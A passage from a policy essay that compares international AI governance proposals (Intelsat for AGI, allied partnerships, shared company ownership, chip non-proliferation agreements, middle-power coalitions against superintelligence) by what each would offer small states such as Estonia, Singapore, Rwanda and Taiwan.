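If the project worked, Estonia would have about 0.2% of the votes under voting by contribution, and its position would depend on where the weights were stored. If the model ran only in France and Germany, Estonia would again rely on hosted access, though from governments bound to it by EU treaties and a common court. A copy in Tallinn, with enough chips to run it, would give Estonia a much stronger claim to independence, but spies could steal the weights from any extra copy.

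### The capability club

ECFR proposes a looser "club" of middle powers. Members would fund joint research on other routes to powerful AI, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world, rather than copy American developers. France and Germany made a start in November 2025 with a Frontier AI Initiative, which 30 leading researchers support. Members would also share their supercomputers. A country outside the EU could use the gigafactories if it paid a reasonable amount and gave Europeans access to its own machines.

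This would cost far less than the Moonshot and would give Washington less to object to. But ECFR expects even a new method to need a great deal of compute, so after a breakthrough the coalition would still face the problem of buying chips. Leicht thinks European research of this kind would produce its first results after American superintelligence was already in use. The club makes most sense as a cheap bet that progress will slow down or change direction, either of which would also give its members time to build.

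A small member with good researchers could do well in the club, since good ideas may come from a small country as easily as from a large one. The exchange of computing power would suit it less, because it has few machines to offer in return.

### How Intelsat worked

Getting chips and avoiding American retaliation would be much smaller problems if the United States belonged to the project. The question would then be how much say the other members had. The best precedent is Intelsat, an organisation that owned and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They think Intelsat is a closer parallel for an AI project than CERN is, because satellites were both commercially and strategically valuable.

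In the early 1960s the United States led in satellite communications and could have built the network alone. It wanted partners because a shared system would impress developing countries during its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the company COMSAT to build the system with other nations, and in 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that set up Intelsat. The United States kept developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

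Members invested money and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system. The United States made the most international telephone calls, so it began with 60.1% of the votes. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

That gave the United States a veto over every decision, but not complete control. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For several of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then outvote all of Europe on those decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

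A small country that joined late had almost no influence on these votes. It did get satellite service, a return on its investment, free use of Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own its ground stations. Its firms could also bid for contracts, but only if they matched others on price and quality.

Intelsat's poor members gained a good deal from choices that Washington made for its own reasons. Washington wanted satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, because they could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations than AT&T's design required. Intelsat's rules also banned price discrimination, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones too.

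American control then declined, as the founders had planned. The interim agreements obliged members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. These capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, though a board based on investment shares still supervised daily business. The United States had accepted this loss of control in advance because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, and it cared most about the early decisions.

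Intelsat lost its importance when its rich members stopped needing it. Its customers moved to regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court developing countries. Members privatised it in 2001. The record is fairly encouraging for small states, which got more than thirty years of useful service, but they got it because of a superpower rivalry they did not control.

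The main difference with AI is that the leading country may be less willing to promise that planned reduction in its votes, as MacAskill and Hadshar accept. A country loses little by promising to give up votes later if it expects its lead to shrink, but if it expects AI to widen its lead, the votes it gives up would be increasingly valuable.

### MacAskill's version for AI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a design based on this history, with a draft treaty. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the design "Intelsat for AGI" and expects many of its details to be wrong.

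The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. All countries "in good standing", meaning roughly those that stay out of frontier training and do not attack members, would receive 10%, half divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

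Votes are proportional to shares, except that companies and individuals get none. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. These would include anything the treaty does not list as major, apparently including the price of access. Major decisions include what values to train into the model, when to deploy it and when to release its weights. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

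Suppose that countries have bought all the available shares and that every country can vote with the shares it holds. The blocking power then works out as follows:

| Who votes against | Share of votes | Can they block an ordinary decision? | Can they block a major decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Any four other founders | At most 15% | No | Yes, because only five founders remain |
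| Every country except the nine founders | About 33% | No | No |

As the last row shows, all the other countries in the world could not block by votes even if they voted together, because the non-founders' 10% and 23% add up to 33% and blocking takes more than 33.3%. New Zealand, by contrast, has as much weight in the founders' vote as Japan, and it and three allies could stop the release of a model.

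The draft treaty is worse for small founders because it leaves out the founders' vote and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Before any of the 23% is sold, only 77% of the shares would have owners. If unsold shares carry no votes, the American 52% would then be 67.5% of the votes, and the United States could make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. The same would happen later if companies rather than countries bought nearly all of the 23%. A small founder should therefore insist on the founders' vote, which protects it far better than its shares do.

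Other parts of the design would give founders some physical control that non-founders would lack. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures would matter most if the United States tried to seize the project after it succeeded.

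They would get money and promises instead. Countries in good standing could buy cheap hosted access to some models, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Rwanda's part of the 10% would come to about 0.035% of the project. If annual profits ever reached $1 trillion, that share would be worth $350 million a year, or more than 2% of Rwanda's present GDP. Singapore would get about $300 million, a tiny fraction of its GDP.

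A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much, 1% would be $10 billion, which is over a fifth of Estonia's annual GDP but less than 2% of Singapore's.

MacAskill thinks the United States might agree because it would keep control of most decisions while others shared the cost and secured its supply of chips. That control makes the plan more realistic but limits what small states could gain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful joint project could itself become very powerful compared with any one of its members. A small state would then have to worry about a majority of the owners as well as the United States.

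### An alliance led by Washington

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the main AI companies, in which the allies would have no formal votes. His model is the F-35 fighter jet programme. Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and others shared the development cost, and each country's contribution affected how much technology it received and how early it got its aircraft. Belfield expects the United States to notify and consult allies about AI in the same way and then decide for itself. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security.

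Belfield thinks allies would still have influence, because they could complain and, if that failed, leave. An American government that wanted their money, chips and researchers would try to keep most of them content. If the United States refused to include them, they might build a joint project of their own, though he considers this a distant second best and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could risk losing American protection.

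A small partner's threat to leave is weak, because it cannot take the data centres with it and the others could easily do without its contribution. A larger partner can also force a smaller one out. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it. Belfield also mentions an older case, in which Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the American project that built the first atomic bomb, and the United States denied them the weapon after the war.

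Belfield suggests that the partnership could send finished models to licensed organisations in each member country, which would run them there under inspection. This would help small states more than a vote would, because a country such as Norway could keep its public services running for some time after a quarrel with Washington. He also considers hosting the models at a central site and giving members access to them. This is safer against theft, but Norway would still depend on access that others could cut off, as it does now.

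In the later stages, chip makers might sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership. This resembles his separate proposal for an agreement on who may buy advanced chips.

### Shares in the companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a simpler kind of joint ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would keep developing AI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. This would require no treaty, and private investors could supply much of the money. An American government project, he points out by contrast, would exclude about 96% of the world's people from ownership. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries, including the United States, a personal reason to protect the companies from seizure.

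Shareholders normally get part of the profits and some votes, but a company can separate the two. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an ordinary share carries one vote and a special share carries 1,000. If a company had 980 ordinary shares and 20 special ones, the holders of the special shares would own 2% of the company and have 95% of the votes (20,000 of 20,980). Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he would allow founders to hold special shares. He also suggests that the US government could offer other countries the right to buy special shares in return for cooperation on issues like export restrictions.

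American law can weaken foreign votes further. A government committee that reviews foreign investment can block a large purchase, cap foreign ownership, or limit what foreign investors may vote on and what information they may see. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the further danger that the chief executive of a company that built AGI might outwit or ignore the board.

Owning shares in an AI company does not change which government has authority over it, and that government decides who can use its models. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) makes this point about the Gulf, whose state funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, and the Qatar Investment Authority both bought small stakes in Anthropic in September 2025. The June 2026 directive still barred Singaporeans and Qataris, like all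 other foreigners, from Anthropic's new models.

So shares are useful to a small state mainly as a source of income. Norway is well placed to earn that income because its oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and would normally buy shares in AI developers as they go public.

That income is only as safe as the owner's legal rights. Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to take some of the profits if an AI company earns enormous sums while its products destroy jobs. A government could do this through a special tax, without confiscating any shares. Even ordinary tax on the company's profits goes mainly to the country where it is incorporated. Bostrom notes that an Intelsat for AGI could more easily exempt foreign members from American tax.

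A government can also take control of a company without taking ownership. In 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands, because it feared losing the company's technology. It suspended the order within weeks, after China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips and hurt European car makers. Estonia could not retaliate against the United States in a similar way.

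Bostrom suggests several protections, including treaties and data centres in other countries. The most unusual is a shared switch. Nine countries, for example, could each hold a digital key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while at least four messages kept arriving. No country could stop the company alone, but six could do so together if Washington seized it. The switch would protect a small state if it held a key and its interests matched those of five other key holders. It would be useless if Washington froze only that state's shares.

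### Taiwan, Singapore and Rwanda as owners

Taiwan has the most to contribute, since any of these projects would probably run on chips made there, but its place in the proposals is the strangest. Leicht does not name it as a member. Belfield includes it, but Taiwan would have to trust that the United States would still want its advice after receiving the chips. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although he would let Taiwan buy shares later. Taiwan would then have neither a switch nor a founder's vote, and its best chance to demand them would be before it promised the project any chips.

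Singapore could afford most of these schemes. It could pay about $3 billion a year towards the Moonshot, buy a board seat in MacAskill's project or add to its shares in AI companies. But joining the Moonshot would mean openly taking sides against Washington. Singapore has avoided doing that for decades, and it could lose the American companies its business depends on.

Rwanda could pay for almost none of this, since half a percent of its GDP is about $75 million a year. MacAskill's project is the only one that would give it a share for free. ECFR's club would offer it a third supplier besides the United States and China. ECFR wants members such as India and Canada to export AI to poorer countries and help them learn to use it. Rwanda would remain a customer, but it could turn to the club if another supplier raised its price or cut it off.

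## The view that states should accept non-proliferation in return for access

Supporters of non-proliferation propose a bargain in which states without frontier AI agree not to build it, or to build it only under inspection. In return, the states that have it provide access to their models, chips or funding. Rwanda can make such a promise even though it cannot afford a share in a frontier project or a gigawatt of data centres.

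A promise not to build frontier models is worth little from a country that could never have built one. The leading powers would grant access mainly in return for the country policing its own territory. A small state can host data centres that nobody inspects, let traders resell chips, or take in a company that wants to escape another country's safety rules. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Many countries could become one, so the leading powers have a reason to want even states with no AI industry to sign.

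A state that accepts non-proliferation gives up something it could not have done alone. It also gains some protection, because a cyberattack or an AI-designed pathogen can cross borders, and poor countries are the least able to respond. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This suggests that many governments would want help with capacity-building in exchange for accepting safety rules.

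Sharing the benefits of frontier AI might also slow the race to build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state has less reason to run a risky project of its own if it trusts that it will receive a share of the benefits from someone else's. But the paper also cites models of competition in which sharing technology intensifies the race, because a state that was too far behind to compete catches up enough to try.

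### Chips for states that accept inspection

Under Belfield's version of the bargain, the Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check that each member's government enforced them. The countries that make advanced chips would agree not to export large quantities of them to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield borrows this structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which puts restrictions on nuclear exports to states without international safeguards.

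The agreement would cover only the newest data-centre chips and the equipment needed to make them. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Even so, losing access to them would hurt a state that wanted to train frontier models, because chips go out of date too quickly for a stockpile to last.

Checking would begin with a registry that records each chip's identity number and owner. Reports from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Auditors would later make random checks and hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. Eventually the chips might transmit their location or let someone disable them remotely.

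The agreement needs the active support of only five producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), so they would have most of the power over it. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China.

A compliant small state would receive permission to buy chips, with no guaranteed price or quantity. Singapore lost that permission under the November chip rule, despite its good export controls. With a published standard and an agency to apply it, Singapore could have cited its certificate of compliance. Rwanda would gain less because it buys too few chips for the restriction to matter much. It would also need a working regulator before it could buy many.

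### Trade among certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme that would put much more trade at stake. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified places, and could also refuse to export chips or models to them. Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

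Suppose a firm in Kigali uses a model from an uncertified country to process insurance claims for European customers. It would have to change models or lose those customers. If China were uncertified, the forbidden model might be Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Rwanda would have traded away its best open-weight fallback.

In the stronger form of the proposal, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, which each government hopes another will make. If the restrictions were already law, governments would have to make an effort to avoid punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

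National regulators would license AI companies, large data centres and frontier models. The suggested threshold for a data centre is about 1,000 advanced chips. The regulators would also inspect the companies, and the organization would audit the regulators. This is meant to reassure the leading states, which fear that foreign inspectors would steal their developers' secrets. A state without inspectors could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, which would keep Rwanda's membership costs low.

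It is less clear who would set the standards. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes states with and without frontier AI, but they also discuss giving powerful states extra influence to encourage them to join, such as permanent seats or votes weighted by GDP. Under GDP weighting, Rwanda would have about 0.01% of the votes. The Financial Action Task Force, another of their models, has about 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow the rules it writes against money laundering.

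The aviation model is a particular problem for Taiwan, because China keeps it out of UN agencies. Taiwan could still join if the new organization were independent of the UN, which the proposal allows. Certifying "jurisdictions" would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

Members would get access to one another's markets. Trager and colleagues also want this organization or another to share safe AI technology, but do not say how much. The certification would cover only civilian AI, leaving the United States and China free to build military and intelligence systems without inspection. A small state that fears attack or coercion would therefore get no protection from the systems that threaten it most.

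### Keeping AI from terrorists and pariah states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It treats non-proliferation mainly as a way to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The rest of the strategy concerns how the great powers deter and compete with one another.

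They would restrict three things:

- Sellers would need a licence for each advanced chip and would report where it went. Officials would visit data centres, and cameras that show signs of tampering would confirm that the chips were still there.
- Developers would protect model weights against well-financed terrorists and disloyal employees. States would agree not to let anyone publish the weights of models as good as an expert virologist.
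- Companies offering hosted models would block dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who wanted sensitive capabilities. A virologist with a legitimate need could still get them.

The exporting government would do most of the chip checks. One of the paper's examples is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and then sends them to China. The United States would encourage China to guard its own chips, as it once helped Russia secure nuclear material. In practice, the great powers would decide which small states were pariahs, because no court or international agency would have that role.

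Hendrycks and colleagues offer other states little in return for non-proliferation. Those states would benefit from fewer terrorist attacks, like everyone else, but they would get no right to buy chips and no share of the profits. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues mention "negotiated benefit-sharing" during a later, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence, but they don't say who would negotiate or what would be shared. Taiwan might even lose from the strategy as a whole, because they urge Western countries to make advanced chips at home, which would weaken Taiwan's control over the chip supply.

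Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could need regular authorisation to keep working. A ministry in Tallinn might then have its own data centre and a copy of a model, yet lose the use of both if someone abroad stopped sending the authorisation. Belfield's plan also includes remote enforcement as an option. A small state could reasonably agree to chips that report which country they are in. It should be much more reluctant to accept chips that a foreign government can turn off, since owning them would give it little more security than hosted access.

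### Resources, access or profits

None of the three proposals specifies what a small state would receive in return. A report by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, divides what leading states and companies could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and profits. These differ in how much the giver gives up, how easily someone could misuse them, and whether the giver could take them back.

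| What the giver shares | Cost to the giver | Risk of misuse | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources: chips | High while chips are scarce | High, since the owner can train or alter models unobserved | Not easily, unless it can disable them remotely |
| Resources: time on cloud computers | High while chips are scarce | Lower, since the provider can check how customers use them | At once |
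| Resources: training for engineers | Fairly low | Fairly low | No, though the engineers may emigrate |
| Access: hosted models | The compute for each answer | Moderate, since the developer can filter requests | At once |
| Access: model weights | Lost sales | High for the most capable models | No |
| Profits: cash | The amount paid | Low, unless the recipient buys dangerous technology with it | Only future payments |
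| Profits: shares in AI companies | The value of the shares | Low | Its government could freeze or tax them |

With AI itself, a small state's independence conflicts with the supplier's wish to prevent misuse, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw model weights once it has handed them over. The leading powers will therefore prefer to offer hosted access, especially to their best models, and a small state that accepts it becomes more dependent on them.

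Money and training largely avoid this conflict, because broadband does not help anyone build a pathogen and a foreign government cannot take back an engineer's education. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with AI for specific purposes, such as health care or farming, because these carry little risk. Many places also need infrastructure before they can use AI. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so free access to Fable would not reach most people there. Even for those online, a $20 monthly subscription costs at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country.

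Cash is the most flexible form, but the record of voluntary generosity is poor. Only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise a share of any enormous future profits before they earn them, when the promise costs little. OpenAI made a similar commitment when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. By early 2025 it was planning to drop the cap to attract more investment, and it did so later that year.

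How the money is divided matters a great deal to small states. If a $10 billion fund gave every UN member the same amount, Rwanda and Estonia would each get about $52 million. If it divided the money by population, Rwanda would get about $17 million and Estonia less than $2 million.

### What governments had offered by late 2026

Governments have so far offered poorer states small sums and many declarations. Dennis and colleagues list two programmes of about $100 million each. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced one for AI in Africa in 2023, and the US State Department announced the other, for access and training in developing countries, in 2024. Together, the two programmes amount to less than 1% of the cost of the United Arab Emirates' first AI cluster. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank financed nearly $8 million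 of foreign purchases of American AI, but this financing is not a gift, since it helps buyers pay an American company.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Representatives from 170 countries attended, and every government had an equal seat. Two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the dialogue. A panel of 40 independent experts presented a scientific assessment, which is useful to governments that cannot test models themselves. However, *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* reports that the dialogue was not meant to produce a binding treaty. The next one is due in New York in 2027.

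The UN's work on capacity-building is at an early stage. A UN-promoted network to help countries acquire AI skills began in Geneva the day before the dialogue. A UN AI fund has also been proposed. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said in July that the fund would not be set up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures.

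In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. According to Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026), the founders include ten African and twelve Asian states, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty, so it is more formal than anything the UN dialogue produced.

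Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the organisation aims to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not oblige China to supply chips or models. Three months later, China proposed export controls on some of its AI technology. For a country like Laos, one of the founders, the organisation may be a useful way to ask Beijing for help, but membership does not guarantee that help. Membership could also make Washington more suspicious. Brazil and Indonesia, two other founders, were among the five countries covered by the American chip rule of November, although the official reason was the risk of smuggling.

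India tried to make access to AI the central issue when it took its turn hosting the international AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, had hoped that India might bargain on behalf of poorer countries, because it was OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's final declaration, which called for wider access to AI but contained only voluntary commitments. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

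India also joined the US-led Pax Silica during the summit. This separate arrangement with Washington may bring India more than the declaration will, but Rwanda is much less likely to obtain one.

None of these initiatives gives a state access in return for accepting limits on AI, which is the bargain that Belfield, and Trager and colleagues, had in mind. The closest existing arrangement is American chip licensing, in which cooperation on enforcement counts in a country's favour. The United States sets the conditions, judges whether a country has met them, and can change them afterwards.

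### Whether the hierarchy would become permanent

The main objection is that states without frontier AI would permanently surrender their chance to catch up. Dennis and colleagues note that the nuclear treaty left a lasting and increasingly resented inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Wiaterek and Snoeij add two other disappointments for poorer countries. These countries have supplied genetic material for research but often failed to get the resulting medicines, and most still have little part in the space economy despite UN promises that space would benefit everyone.

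A leading power could also restrict technology that companies would otherwise have sold, then ease the restriction for countries that sign a non-proliferation agreement. Poor states would be accepting non-proliferation in return for access they would have had anyway.

Belfield answers that the hierarchy exists anyway, because the United States already restricts chips worldwide with support from both parties. His agreement would at least give excluded states a way back in. His plan and the certification scheme are also more equal on paper than the nuclear treaty, because they do not list which states may have the technology. Any state could build frontier AI if it met the standards, and so could a coalition like the one in Leicht's Moonshot, though cost would be the barrier for a state as small as Estonia.

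This answer is convincing about chips today but less convincing about the future. The US government soon dropped both the diffusion rule and the controls on Fable 5. A treaty with dozens of members would be more predictable, which Singapore would value, but harder to end if it turned out to be unfair.

How much a small state gives up depends on how the rules define what is off limits. Belfield's agreement applies to the newest chips, so older ones would become unrestricted as better ones appeared. A small state would always be a few years behind but would keep advancing. A limit based on what a model can do, such as the proposed ban on publishing models with expert virology skills, would instead restrict more states and companies each year, as cheaper computing made them able to build such models. That ban may be justified, since a published model of this kind could help kill millions of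 people. But a state that signs should know that it is giving up more than it first appears.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make a moral case for sharing that does not depend on a bargain. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They contrast a family of London surgeons, who kept their invention of the obstetric forceps secret for generations, with Volvo, which let other car makers use its three-point seat belt for free. One of their arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it loses force once people's basic needs are met. That argument therefore supports Rwanda's claim much better than Singapore's.

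Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also separate the claim to benefit from the technology from the claim to a say in how others govern it. A regime could satisfy the first claim while a few governments still made every decision and everyone else received good medicine and a yearly payment. Many poor states might accept that, and it could greatly improve their citizens' lives. But they would not be independent, because they would have little power to object if the payments stopped.

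A small state can ask for terms that reduce this danger. It could insist on cash, training and infrastructure before it gives anything up, and on an automatic right to leave if the promised access ends. A fixed expiry date would force the leading powers to bargain again, although by then they might need the small state's cooperation less. Taiwan is in the best position to demand such terms, because Belfield's agreement could hardly work without it. Singapore could offer its experience in testing AI and its knowledge of where chips go. Rwanda would need to negotiate alongside many other states in its position, and their strongest argument would be that a regime meant to prevent havens must include them.

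## The view that no state should build superintelligence

Under a non-proliferation bargain, small states hold back while the leading powers keep building. Some researchers think the leading powers should also stop before they reach superintelligence. They argue that no access deal or ownership share would protect a weaker state from a country that had superintelligence. They therefore think weaker states should use whatever influence they have to prevent anyone from building it.

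### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that the United States and China fail to agree on limits and that AI becomes able to do most AI research itself. The country with the best AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead would keep growing, though other researchers dispute this. The paper expects such a race to end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world permanently, a superpower that is falling behind attacks while it still can, or people lose control of the AI, which could kill everyone.

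Middle powers could do little about it alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or equipment, but the paper expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to specify which research would trigger an attack, and rivals might not believe the threat. Their remaining option is to back one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

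The wager pays off only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and then respects its ally's independence although nobody can make it do so. All four must happen, so their chances multiply. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier conditions hold | Chance that everything so far has gone well |
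|---|---|---|
| The patron wins the race | 60% | 60% |
| It keeps control of its AI | 70% | 42% |
| It avoids a great war | 80% | 34% |
| It respects its ally | 50% | 17% |

Even if every condition had a 90% chance, the wager would fail about a third of the time.

A neutral state faces some of the same dangers, however. Suppose there is a 30% chance that whoever wins will respect its independence. Its overall chance is then 70% × 80% × 30%, which is also 17%. On these figures, having a patron improves the state's chance by almost nothing, but a patron that was more likely to win or more loyal could improve it a good deal. The argument is therefore more convincing as a case against the race than against choosing a side once the race is under way.

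Taiwan has in effect already made the wager by relying on American weapons. The war condition is also worst for Taiwan, since the two superpowers might well fight over the island. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have treated sudden shifts in power as a cause of war. Singapore has so far avoided choosing a patron, and Rwanda has little to offer one.

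### A coalition of middle powers

The same researchers later proposed that middle powers form a coalition, without waiting for the United States or China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would accept inspection of their own AI work and pressure everyone else to do the same.

Members of the agreement would first put pressure on non-members by restricting exports of AI chips and software to them and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, the penalties would rise with each breach, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would define the breaches and penalties in advance, and all members would act together, so a country would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

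In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence on the grounds that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. Small states should be wary of stretching this rule, because they depend more than other states on the ban on using force.

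The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. A government could therefore sign early without having to impose sanctions before the coalition was large enough for them to matter, though signing alone might still annoy Washington.

### Who could meet the thresholds

In 2025, world GDP was about $117 trillion and world population about 8.2 billion, so the coalition would need a combined GDP of about $23 trillion and a population of about 1.65 billion.

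| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Both thresholds met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Canada and Australia | 22% | 6% | No |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU and the African Union | Just over 20% | 24% | Barely |
| EU, Canada, Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria | 35% | 19.8% | No |
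| All states with fewer than 10 million people | About 7% | About 4% | No |

The rich democracies can meet the GDP threshold fairly easily. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* points out that the EU's economy is larger than China's at current prices. They fall far short of the population threshold, and the simplest remedy would be to add India, which has almost 18% of the world's people. But India has joined Pax Silica and wants more access to AI, so it is unlikely to help found this coalition. The absence of one large country could also leave the coalition below the GDP threshold, since the EU and India without Germany would have only about 17% of world GDP.

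Small states would rarely change the outcome. The ten-member group in the table is about 16 million people short. Rwanda and Singapore, with 20 million people between them, could make up the difference, but so could South Africa alone. Small African states would add somewhat more to a joint EU and African coalition, because its margin on GDP is thin.

Taiwan has less than 1% of the world's GDP but could do more than almost any other member to make the export controls work. But it is very unlikely to sign, because it relies on American weapons.

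### Retaliation and embargoes

The United States could undermine the coalition by threatening or rewarding members one at a time, much as it could with Leicht's Moonshot. One of the proposal's authors conceded that the first version did not address this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. He thought the coalition would ultimately hold only if its governments were convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone or effectively abolish their states.

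That reply is honest, but it gives a small member little reassurance. If the United States threatened Estonia's access to AI, Estonia could give in and be penalized by the coalition, or refuse and be penalized by the United States. Germany would have a much better chance of getting either side to compromise.

An embargo would also hurt the countries that imposed it. The United States and China together produce about 43% of world GDP, so a coalition that had only just reached its threshold would have less than half the GDP of the two countries it might have to boycott. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its GDP, so boycotting both countries could ruin its economy.

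According to the proposal, the coalition becomes cheaper to join as it grows, because more of each member's trade is with other members. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, leaving the last holdout with few trading partners. But by the proposal's own account, even complete isolation might not stop a government that believed superintelligence was close and would bring total victory. In that case, the embargoes are meant to at least slow the research while middle powers prepare a military deterrent. A small state would bear its share of the embargo and then depend on larger members for the deterrent.

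### A freeze led by Washington and Beijing

The superpowers could instead lead the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

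The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than went into several leading models of 2025, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans research into better general-purpose training methods, because these could let developers keep making more capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

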